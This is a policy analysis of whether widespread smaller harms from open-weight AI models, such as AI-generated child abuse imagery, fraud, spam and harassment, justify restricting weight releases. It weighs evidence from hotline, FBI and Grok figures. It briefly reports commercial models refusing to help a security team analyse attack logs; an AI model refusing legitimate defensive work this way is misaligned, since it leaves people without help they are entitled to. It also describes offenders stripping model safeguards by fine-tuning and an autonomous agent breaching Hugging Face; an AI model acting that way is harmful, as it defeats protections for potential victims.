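# Can widespread smaller harms justify restricting open-weight AI models, or only the risk of catastrophe?

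## What does it mean to restrict a model's weights, and on what grounds could it be done?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the learned numbers that determine what a model does, and anyone who has them can run, alter and share the model without asking the developer. The image generator Stable Diffusion and the language model DeepSeek-R1 were both released this way. A weight restriction is any rule or decision that stops or limits such a release. People who favour restrictions often worry about catastrophe, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Open-weight models also contribute to many smaller harms, including sexual abuse imagery, fraud, spam and harassment, and whether these could justify a restriction on their own is a separate question.

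### What happens when a developer publishes weights

Weights are the numbers in a model that a developer adjusts during training, over a very large number of examples, until the outputs are satisfactory. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, explained in its 2024 report on open weights that data and architecture matter too, but the weights hold what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) prefers "open-weight" to "open-source" because many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. They can still use or change the model with the weights alone.

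The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which is further training that alters its behaviour, often with little data and ordinary hardware. People fine-tune models to work in languages the developer neglected or to do specialised professional tasks. They can also use fine-tuning to remove safeguards. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous material before release, but *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the effect. Some safeguards take even less work to remove. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a filter against sexual images, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that anyone who downloaded the system could disable it. Offenders don't need the skill to do this themselves, because one capable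 person can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for others to download.

A developer cannot undo a release. Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, can take a file down, which stops new downloads from that site, but people who already have copies can keep and share them. The French company Mistral released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central party that could honour a takedown request. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues observe in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that users run open models on their own computers, on rented ones or through a hosting firm, and that the developer does not see their requests by default in any of these cases. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer gives up the ability to monitor usage, limit its rate, revoke access,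 update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model off for each downloaded copy. Licence terms are a weak replacement for these controls. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open models, but Chinese military users allegedly adopted them anyway, according to Özcan and colleagues.

Much of the value of open weights also comes from this loss of control. Local copies let users keep sensitive data on their own machines, let researchers inspect a model's internals, and free users from dependence on a few companies. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The response team had more than 17,000 recorded attacker events to analyse, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2,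 an open-weight model running on its own machines. Restricting weights takes away uses like this along with the harmful ones.

### The forms a restriction can take

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access to a model as a spectrum, from a system that only the company's own staff can use to a full release of weights, data and code. The spectrum includes a point past which the developer cannot undo the release. Every restriction on weights keeps a model short of that point, either temporarily or permanently.

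The bluntest restriction is a ban on releasing the weights, though it need not cover every model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would keep only its top tier of systems from open release. A company or an industry body can adopt the same rule without a law. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. The developer suspends release of models in the red zone until a new evaluation.

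Under a licensing system, a developer needs approval before releasing a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two proposals that reached the US Congress in early December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require such approval for advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would set government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

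Export control forbids transfers to foreign persons without a licence. Since a public download reaches every country at once, a strict export control on weights would amount to a ban on publishing them. The US has not gone that far. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 did control weights, but only those of closed models, as the online journal Just Security noted, and the Trump administration then declined to enforce it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department turned to hosted models and told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. The department withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to the tracker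 Digital Policy Alert. The episode shows how a government can restrict access to a model while the developer still holds the only copies. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are published, export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

Staged release delays the publication of a model's weights. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and released the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The delay gives the developer time to find problems and defenders time to prepare. It helps only if they use that time, because the weights are still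 published in the end and publication can't be undone.

The remaining option is to keep the weights private and let people use the model only through the developer's servers. OpenAI did this with the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. It filtered sexual content out of the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, screened the finished images and suspended suspicious accounts. Hosting makes such controls possible but does not guarantee them. In late December 2025, users of Grok, a hosted system, produced sexualised images of real people in large numbers. A company may also keep its weights private for reasons unrelated to safety. Commey notes that controlled access protects subscription revenue. Companies usually choose staged release or hosted access themselves. When a state imposes prohibition, licensing or export control, it overrides that choice and so needs a public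 justification.

### Grave, numerous, or all at once

Diffuse harm consists of many separate incidents, each far smaller than a catastrophe, with different offenders and victims. For example, a teenager puts a classmate's photograph through a "nudify" app built on an open image model, and unconnected people elsewhere do the same to other victims.

A catastrophic threshold is a level of harm, such as a number of deaths or an amount of damage, below which a law or policy does not apply. Companies often state theirs in words rather than numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Meta's framework covers risks such as cyberattack and biological weapons and prescribes "do not release" for a model that it rates High. A model whose only harmful capability was making convincing nude images of real people would not fall under those categories. According to the same report,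 such company frameworks give less emphasis to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person that someone makes or shares without consent.

When people call harms "small" or "large", they often conflate three properties that can easily vary independently: how grave the harm is to one victim, how many victims there are, and whether the harm reaches them in one event.

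| Harm | Gravity for one victim | Number of victims | One event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) | Very grave | Many | No |
| Spam | Slight | Very many | No |
| Release of an engineered pathogen | Often fatal | Very many | Yes |
| Cyberattack that halts card payments for a day | Slight for most | Very many | Yes |

Unlike spam, which is diffuse and minor, CSAM is diffuse but serious, whether photographed or generated by AI. A rule that acts only on mass-casualty events therefore cannot exclude CSAM for being trivial or rare. It excludes CSAM because of the last column, and a defender of the rule has to explain why that column should count for so much. One reason is that separate incidents leave time to learn and tighten the rules between them, while a pandemic does not. The reply is that the lessons may come too late, since NTIA itself warned that evidence strong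 enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the models in question had been released.

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the risk it adds to what closed models, earlier open models and older tools already make possible. If an offender can do the same damage with a model already on thousands of hard drives, the marginal risk of a new release is small, however bad the damage.

A downstream rule applies to the offender, the content, or the service that carries or enables the harm, rather than to the model. One example is the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets the distribution of intimate images without consent.

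A model-level rule, by contrast, puts a duty or a ban on those who make, adapt or host models, but does not generally ban releasing weights. Under Arkansas's Act 827 of April 2025, for example, the attorney general may sue the developer or provider of an image generator that someone used to make deepfakes, if it had no reasonable safeguards against them.

### Three positions

Some hold that only a risk of catastrophe justifies withholding weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) grants that release has clear benefits but draws the line at models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, whose release it calls irresponsible. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) gives a somewhat wider list of severe threats: help with biological or chemical weapons, successful attacks on critical national infrastructure, and highly effective manipulation. It adds that a model too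 dangerous to publish today might be safe to publish later, once defences improve. The argument for restricting only catastrophic risks is roughly that withholding a model deprives every honest user of it in order to hinder a dishonest minority, and that downstream rules can deal with fraud or harassment by acting on the offender, the content or the service involved, but can do little after an engineered pandemic.

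Others answer that harm is harm, and that enough of it can justify withholding weights whether or not it arrives all at once. Commey does not campaign for this view, but the paper's model shows its structure well. The model scores a release policy by its benefits minus its harms over time, discounted, minus a one-time loss for what nobody can recall:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the flow of benefits, H the flow of harm, ρ the discount rate and I the irreversible loss. Ordinary misuse by opportunists is part of H, and the formula counts it however small it is. Suppose that open release causes a steady extra harm of m a year compared with hosted access. Its discounted total is m/ρ, so at a discount rate of 5 per cent each unit of yearly harm weighs as much as a single loss of twenty units. A large enough m can therefore make open release the worse option even without a catastrophe.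 But benefits accumulate in the same way, and in Commey's calculations each of the four policies compared, from hosted access to minimally restricted open weights, comes out best under some assumptions. Tse and colleagues add that small increases in risk can compound across successive releases even when each release looks acceptable by itself.

A third group accepts that the accumulated harm calls for action on the models themselves, but would not ban open weights in general. Kamachee and colleagues treat sexual deepfakes as a serious abuse that a small number of poorly safeguarded open models made easy. They propose that developers filter sexual material out of training data, test how models behave after hostile fine-tuning, and release them in stages. They also want hosting sites to remove models designed for abuse. They argue that these steps could substantially reduce the harm without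 banning powerful open-weight models.

This last, duties-only view is not sharply separated from the others. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls banning open models "a terrible idea", yet wants every developer to reduce the foreseeable risks of ordinary use. MacCarthy would also outlaw any model that failed its safety review and enforce this through hosting sites and cloud companies, which amounts to a ban on any model that cannot pass. How far the duties-only view differs from the others in practice depends on how demanding the review is, and on whether an open-weight developer can pass it at all when users can remove the model's safeguards.

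## How much sexual abuse imagery comes from open-weight models?

The organisations that count AI-made sexual abuse imagery do not break their totals down by the kind of model that produced the images, so any estimate of the open-weight share has to rest on indirect evidence, such as what offenders advise each other to use. The totals can also mislead. The best-known one, a rise to about 1.5 million US reports in 2025, consisted mostly of false alarms.

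### What the British hotline counted

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that searches for child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed. According to its *Harm without limits* (2026), IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. AI material remains a small part of what the IWF handles.

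The total number of AI-generated images and videos grew by roughly 15 per cent in 2025, far less than the number of videos alone. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a combined total of 15,036 for 2024 and 2025, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024 after subtracting the roughly 8,000 from 2025. Still images must have fallen, from about 7,000 to about 4,600. The IWF's figures for 2025 therefore point to a switch from stills to video more than to a surge in volume. Its analysts have the same impression, and they think the release of several open video models that year may have contributed, though the IWF does not record this.

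Of the AI-generated videos that the Internet Watch Foundation saw in 2025, 65 per cent fell into Category A, the most severe class in UK sentencing, which covers penetrative acts, sadism and sexual activity with animals. Among the other criminal videos it saw that year, the figure was 43 per cent.

None of these numbers measures how much AI CSAM exists, and the 8,029 items are best read as a minimum. The count depends on where analysts look and what the public reports. Analysts label an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata shows that it is, so the most realistic fakes may be counted as photographs. They also cannot see what offenders keep on their own machines or exchange over encrypted connections.

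### What made up the 1.5 million American reports

In the United States, companies that find suspected CSAM on their services must report it to the CyberTipline, which is run by a nonprofit, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC passes the reports to the police. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Many people have read the rise from 2024 to 2025 as a 22-fold increase in AI-made abuse images.

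The reporting form has a single checkbox marked "Generative AI", and a ticked box does not necessarily mean that a company found a new AI image. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that a company may also tick it after receiving a text prompt asking for such an image, catching a user uploading a known abuse photograph to an AI tool, or finding old abuse photographs in the data it was collecting to train a model.

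Scans of training data account for most of the 2025 jump. Amazon filed 1,098,047 reports after scanning images and videos from the public web that it planned to use for training. It had set its matching software to flag anything remotely similar to known CSAM, and human reviewers later found that 99.60 per cent of the matches were false positives. Amazon confirmed 4,376 items and withdrew the other 1,093,671 reports. The confirmed items came from the public web, not from Amazon's models. In an interview carried by The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), CyberTipline director Fallon McNulty called the volume "an outlier" and said that Amazon had provided almost no information about where the material came from.

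NCMEC has since published a breakdown of the 2025 reports:

| What the report concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users running an AI tool on an existing CSAM file, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000+ |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
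| Users generating or possessing AI CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | 3,000+ |
| Too little information to tell | 133,000+ |

Without Amazon's scans, between 330,000 and 400,000 reports connected with AI remain for 2025, depending on how one treats the rounding. That is five or six times the 2024 figure. The true growth may be steeper, because Amazon's AI division also filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If those also came from training data, the comparable figure for 2024 is about 36,000. Some of the rise, however, could reflect companies looking harder.

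It is less clear how many of these reports involve an AI-made image. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* combines three rows of the table into a total of 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI CSAM, which is under 1 per cent of the 21.3 million reports it received on all subjects. Most of the 182,000 concern people who ran an AI tool on an existing abuse file, and such a report does not establish what the tool produced. NCMEC's staff classed more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated over the three years to December 2025, while the companies submitting files flagged just over 11,000. The CyberTipline received 61.8 million files of all kinds in 2025 alone.

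Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume", before NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) published the breakdown in March. That conclusion now looks a little too strong, but it is still much closer to the evidence than the headline figure of 1.5 million. In October, Tangermann's *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (2026) was still presenting that figure as the number of instances of AI-generated CSAM.

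A more basic limitation of the CyberTipline is that companies file over 99 per cent of its reports, and they report what they detect on their own services. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home will appear in the figures only if the images later turn up on a service that scans for them. OpenAI, whose main products are closed, filed 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025. That number depends on how many people made attempts and how many of those attempts OpenAI noticed. If offenders moved from hosted services to open models, the number of reports could fall while the amount of imagery grew.

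### How many people are victims

Surveys come closer to measuring how many people are affected. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, a study of 11 countries by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol estimated that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year, a figure that must be a projection from samples. In the worst-affected countries, this happened to one child in 25. Thorn, an American child-safety nonprofit, found that one young person in 17 had personally experienced deepfake abuse and that one in eight knew a victim. Gioino (2026), in *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM*, reports these results without the sample size, so their precision is hard to judge.

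Confirmed cases are far fewer. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified children whom offenders depicted in AI CSAM, and in many of these cases the offender had direct access to the child. This count is compatible with a total of a million or more, because most victims never come to the attention of an American hotline and some will not know that the images exist.

Many offenders are themselves young. In a Spanish case in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward, and investigators linked 11 boys to making or circulating the images. South Korea had a much larger wave in 2024, which reached more than 200 schools and universities as well as the military. There, 92 per cent of the victims were in their teens or twenties, and over 80 per cent of the people police arrested were teenagers.

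Good figures for adults are harder to find, because the large counts are of images, not people. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) cites one exception, from researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego. At its peak in 2023, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people held 43,000 videos of 3,800 individuals, or about 11 per person. The forum has since closed. This count cannot show what proportion of adults are victims, because it covers only people whose images reached that forum.

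### Harm where nobody photographed any abuse

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) sets out seven kinds of harm from synthetic imagery. It answers a 2018 argument by the philosophers Moen and Sterri that sexual material involving no real child may not be inherently harmful and might keep some people from abusing children.

Their most direct reply is that much AI CSAM depicts real children. Some are survivors of abuse. The IWF describes a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders circulate AI models that produce new images of her. Another survivor told the *Guardian* she feared that altered images could make it look as though she had enjoyed the abuse. Other children had never been abused before, and the offender had only an ordinary photograph of them.

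In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70 per cent of survivors of photographed abuse said they constantly feared that someone who had seen the images would recognise them, and 30 per cent said this had happened. AI-generated images add to the number in circulation. Ó Ciardha and colleagues say researchers do not yet know whether AI images cause a distinct pattern of trauma, but they see little reason to expect familiar symptoms such as shame and anxiety to be absent.

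Offenders can also use fabricated images for blackmail. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude picture and the offender made one, then used it to demand real ones. Fabricated images of the child were involved in 11 per cent of the financial sexual extortion reports in which analysts could identify the tactics. Fabrication removes much of the protection that children used to get from never sharing an intimate picture.

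Even wholly fictional images, for which the "no victim" argument is most plausible, can harm real children. An investigator who receives a realistic image has to find out whether the child exists and needs rescuing, which leaves less time to help real victims. This harm occurs regardless of how the images affect the people who look at them.

It is less certain that viewing leads to abuse. Protect Children, a Finnish organisation, surveyed 5,171 people who used CSAM on the dark web. Forty-four per cent said that viewing it had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37 per cent said they had sought contact afterwards. But the respondents were already looking for CSAM, and the survey cannot separate the effect of the material from the interest that led them to it. The survey also predates current image generators. Some older population studies found fewer sexual offences where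 pornography was easier to get, but they had no controlled comparison either. Ó Ciardha and colleagues think that escalation is a serious risk and that the harms outweigh any speculative benefit. They leave open whether some carefully controlled synthetic material, not built from images of real children, could help certain people avoid offending.

AI CSAM is a grave harm whether or not it leads to escalation, because it injures the children recognisable in it, is used for blackmail and wastes police time.

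### The evidence that offenders prefer open weights

The best evidence about which models offenders choose comes from their own conversations. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) have seen members of dark-web forums warn each other against cloud services, and some forums ban anyone who tries to use one to generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Members worry that a provider will keep records and that the police could trace users. Running an open model on a private computer avoids both problems. The IWF calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate CSAM, but it doesn't give a percentage.

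Offenders have little reason to mislead each other about this, and their explanation follows from what a developer gives up by releasing weights. But the analysts can observe only the people who frequent such forums, who are unusually committed and careful. A schoolboy who wants a nude picture of a classmate is more likely to use an app he found through a search or an advertisement, and he probably does not know what model it runs on. It may well be an open one, since Kamachee and colleagues trace a supply chain in which adapted open models power commercial "undressing" apps. In that case, the harm still depends on a release of weights, even though the service is hosted. They also found that a handful of open-weight models dominate sexual AI video.

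In October 2026 Bloomberg published a feature on open models and CSAM that quoted Rebecca Portnoff, who heads data science at Thorn and co-wrote the paper on harms. According to Tangermann's summary of the feature, Portnoff counts more than 500 open models in use for CSAM, up from fewer than a dozen two years earlier. Bloomberg also described dark-web communities with hundreds of thousands of members.

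Portnoff's count of 500 models is evidence of how widely the tools have spread, but it does not measure how many images they produce. One popular model could account for more images than the other 499 together. The IWF found 202 models on a single forum in December 2025, many of them small adaptations of existing models for a particular victim or type of image. If Portnoff's count includes adaptations like these, most of the 500 could derive from a few original releases.

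Many people also try to misuse closed services. Thorn's *2025 impact report* covers 11 companies that committed to its safety principles. By their own account, they blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content within a year, and platforms removed hundreds of models that people had built to create child abuse imagery. The blocked attempts produced no images, but their number suggests that some would-be offenders start with whatever service is at hand, and that closed services would account for a larger share of the imagery if providers blocked less.

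Open-weight models therefore probably produce most of the CSAM that committed offenders generate with AI, but the evidence doesn't support a particular percentage. There is weaker evidence that they produce most sexual images of adults or most of the images teenagers make of each other, and the largest documented outbreak involved a closed model.

### What happened with Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which hosts the image generator and built it into its social network, X. Anyone on X could reply to a person's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

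Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

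The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a wider definition and got a higher number. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group classed 12,995 images in a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised. Scaled up to the group's total of 4.6 million images, that gives about three million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. With only 101 cases, chance alone could put the real number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Musk had sued the group in 2023, so it was not a neutral party, but the newspaper's separate and more cautious estimate was of the same order of magnitude.

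Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes, measured the rate by analysing Grok's public posts over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that she found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. The other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour between them, according to TechSpot. By that measure, Grok, a closed system, was producing about 85 times as many as those sites combined.

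These totals and the IWF's 8,029 count different things. The campaign group's definition of a sexualised image included people in underwear or swimwear and did not depend on consent. Many of the pictures would not meet a legal definition of CSAM or of intimate imagery, though they could still humiliate the person shown. Estimates of how many images showed children also depend on which images are counted. AI Forensics (2026) found that 2 per cent of the Grok images it collected showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that figure is not limited to sexualised images.

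The comparison with other sources is also uneven, because Grok posted its images publicly and researchers could collect millions of them. Nobody can do that for models running on private computers. Researchers can therefore establish only that Grok was the largest visible source of sexualised images that winter, though it may have been the largest overall.

Even with these reservations, the episode shows how badly a hosted system can fail. xAI went more than a week without using its controls effectively. Grok was also free, needed no technical skill and, unlike a downloaded model, came with a ready audience. A ban on releasing weights would not have prevented this.

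Hosting allowed a late correction that would not have been possible with a published model. On 8 January X limited image generation on Grok's public account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week it barred requests to that account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok's own app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

When a company hosts a model, the police can also ask it for information, provided it keeps and shares useful records. In 2025 more than half of xAI's reports to the CyberTipline contained too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence took place. NCMEC says xAI's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

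## How much fraud, spam and harassment comes from open-weight models?

Nobody knows how much fraud, spam or harassment depends on open-weight models. Official statistics give usable figures for how much money people lose to fraud, but poor figures for how much of that loss involved AI. Almost no data exist on which models the offenders used, so the evidence linking these harms to open-weight models is much weaker than it is for sexual abuse imagery.

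A proper estimate needs four quantities: the total harm (H), the share of it in which offenders used AI (a), the share of that in which the AI was an open-weight model (o), and the share of that which would not have happened without the open-weight model (c). The harm that open weights add is the product of all four:

added harm = H × a × o × c

Because the quantities are multiplied together, modest uncertainty about each one makes the result very uncertain. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people who complained to the bureau about online fraud in 2025 had lost $17.7 billion. If a is 4 per cent, o is 5 per cent and c is 2 per cent, open weights added less than $1 million of that. If the three shares are 50, 80 and 50 per cent, open weights added about $3.5 billion. These shares are invented for illustration, but the published evidence does not rule out either set.

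### How much money fraud takes

The FBI's figures come from complaints the public files with its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The IC3 received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion across all internet crime, 26 per cent more than in 2024. Fraud made up about 85 per cent of the losses.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, keeps a separate database. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion. IC3 contributes to that database, so the two totals overlap and shouldn't be added together.

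Both figures are well below the true losses, because most victims never complain to anyone official. The FTC cites an earlier study in which only 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Allowing for this, it estimates that fraud may have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times what they reported. This is the top of its range and depends heavily on assumptions about victims who don't report.

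UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts the amount stolen through fraud in Britain in 2025 at £1.28 billion, across about 4.1 million cases. UK Finance is the banks' trade body and counts confirmed cases from its members. Of the total, £576.4 million was authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money. Persuasive text, a cloned voice or a fake video could plausibly help with this kind of fraud. AI contributes little to other kinds, such as the £109.8 million taken with lost and stolen cards, which thieves typically get by distracting the owner or trapping the card in a cash machine.

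### How much of the fraud involved AI

The FBI's 2025 report includes a count of complaints related to AI, a label missing from its tables for earlier years. There were 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million. The share varies a good deal by type of crime:

| Type of crime | Reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share of losses | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
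| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| Harassment and stalking | $28 million | $1.4 million | 5.2% | 3.5% |
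| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% | 2.2% |

The label means only that the complaint mentions AI, so it can include cases in which the criminals used none. For example, a swindler who sells shares in an imaginary AI trading robot may write every message without AI, and the victim's complaint will still mention it. Such pitches are common enough that the FTC has sued companies for exaggerating how much their AI could earn for customers.

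The label also misses cases in which the victim never suspected AI, and this is probably the larger error. The FBI concludes from the gap between the $632 million and the $8.65 billion lost to investment fraud that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap does not prove it, because it would be the same if most investment fraudsters had used very little AI.

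British victims mention AI even less often. The City of London Police, the national lead force for fraud, counted 956 reports in the year to March 2026 in which the victim identified AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before. Losses in those reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. The £9.6 million is about 1 per cent of the £879.8 million that victims reported losing to investment fraud alone in 2025, according to the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026). Some of the rise in reports may reflect victims who have heard more about deepfakes and are quicker to suspect one.

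Trends in the totals don't settle how much AI contributes to fraud either. UK Finance found that losses to criminals posing as bank staff or police fell to £55.5 million, the lowest since 2020, and losses to criminals posing as a company's chief executive fell to £5.6 million. One would expect these scams to grow if cloned voices and polished impersonation were driving British fraud. Investment, romance, purchase and advance-fee scams together grew by 35 per cent, to £437 million. But banks have better tools against redirected payments than against a customer who believes in a fake investment, so their defences alone could explain the pattern. Investment and romance scams can also run for years before the victim notices, so some of the losses that banks confirmed in 2025 must come from scams that began when AI tools were much weaker.

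*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (Consumer Federation of America, 2026) gives a much larger figure for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion. The group puts the true cost of online crime at about seven times the FBI's total, and multiplying the FBI's $893 million AI figure by seven also gives about $6.3 billion. If that is how the group reached its estimate, the estimate has all the weaknesses of the FBI's AI label and also depends on a guess about unreported cases.

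INTERPOL's 2026 threat assessment, as reported by Zawya, puts worldwide losses to financial fraud at $442 billion in 2025 and calls AI-enhanced fraud 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. Even if that ratio is right, it does not show what share of fraud uses AI, or that AI causes the extra profit, since well-organised gangs may both adopt new tools sooner and earn more anyway. INTERPOL also expects fraud to escalate significantly over the next three to five years, largely because of AI, but that forecast should not count as harm that has occurred.

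### Spam: more AI writing, but how much more harm?

The best data on AI use is for spam. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the email-security company Barracuda to study unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025 (Barracuda, *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, 2025). They trained software to recognise AI-written messages, and assumed that humans wrote the emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which let them check how often the software mistook human writing for AI writing. By what they call a conservative estimate, AI was writing at least 51 per cent of the spam by April 2025.

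The same method found AI text in about 14 per cent of business email compromise attacks, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee to send money. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about this crime that reached the FBI, or 0.5 per cent, mentioned AI. The comparison is imperfect because the first figure covers attempts and the second covers complaints, but it suggests that the FBI's count misses many cases in which AI produced only text. If successful attacks used AI as often as attempted ones, AI had some part in roughly $430 million of the 2025 losses from this crime, 14 times the $30 million in complaints that mentioned it. In many of those cases, AI may only have corrected the grammar of an email that the criminal would have sent anyway.

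The 51 per cent figure is a share of messages, not a measure of harm. How much money people lose to spam depends on how many messages criminals send, how many get past the filters, how many recipients respond, and how much each one loses. AI could write half of all spam without changing any of these numbers.

The study also covered only emails that had already been detected, according to Greenberg's *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated*. Barracuda's title is therefore misleading, since a message that a filter has caught usually does not reach the inbox. The AI-written share of the spam that people read could be higher if better wording helps messages get past filters, or lower if the senders who automate their writing are the careless bulk mailers whom filters stop most easily.

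The researchers have described the danger differently. The lead author, Hao, told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to fix typos and grammar, not to change their strategy, and that this makes spam harder to detect and potentially more convincing. Shein (2025) reports in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that co-author Asaf Cidon does not think AI-generated spam is a worry so long as it remains text. Both views fit the data. Clean grammar removes one warning sign, but filters also use the sender's address, the links and the pattern of sending, which better prose doesn't hide.

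The evidence is firmer on what happens once someone opens a message. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 participants. The researchers searched the web for each person's email address and had a language model write a message around what they found. These messages drew almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing emails. The advantage held whether a human or a model had written the generic emails, so the gain came from the personal details and not from machine-written prose as such. Criminals have long been able to research a victim by hand, but a model makes it cheap enough to do for thousands of people. The experiment measured clicks, which do not always lead to losses.

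None of this work shows which models the spammers used. Barracuda's software separates AI text from human text, which is much easier than telling one model's text from another's. AI-written spam began to rise in November 2022, when ChatGPT, a closed service, came out and before capable open-weight chat models were widely available. This timing is weak evidence that the early adopters used closed models and found them good enough, but it doesn't show what spammers use now.

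### Text-based harassment

There is even less evidence on harassment. The FBI received 21,557 complaints of harassment or stalking in 2025, and 763 of them mentioned AI. It does not separate threatening messages from fake nude pictures, cloned voices or other uses of AI, so the 763 are not a count of text-based harassment. Of 4,826 complaints about threats of violence, 95 mentioned AI. The FBI is also an unusual place to report harassment, since many victims would go to the social network involved or the local police instead, and many would tell nobody.
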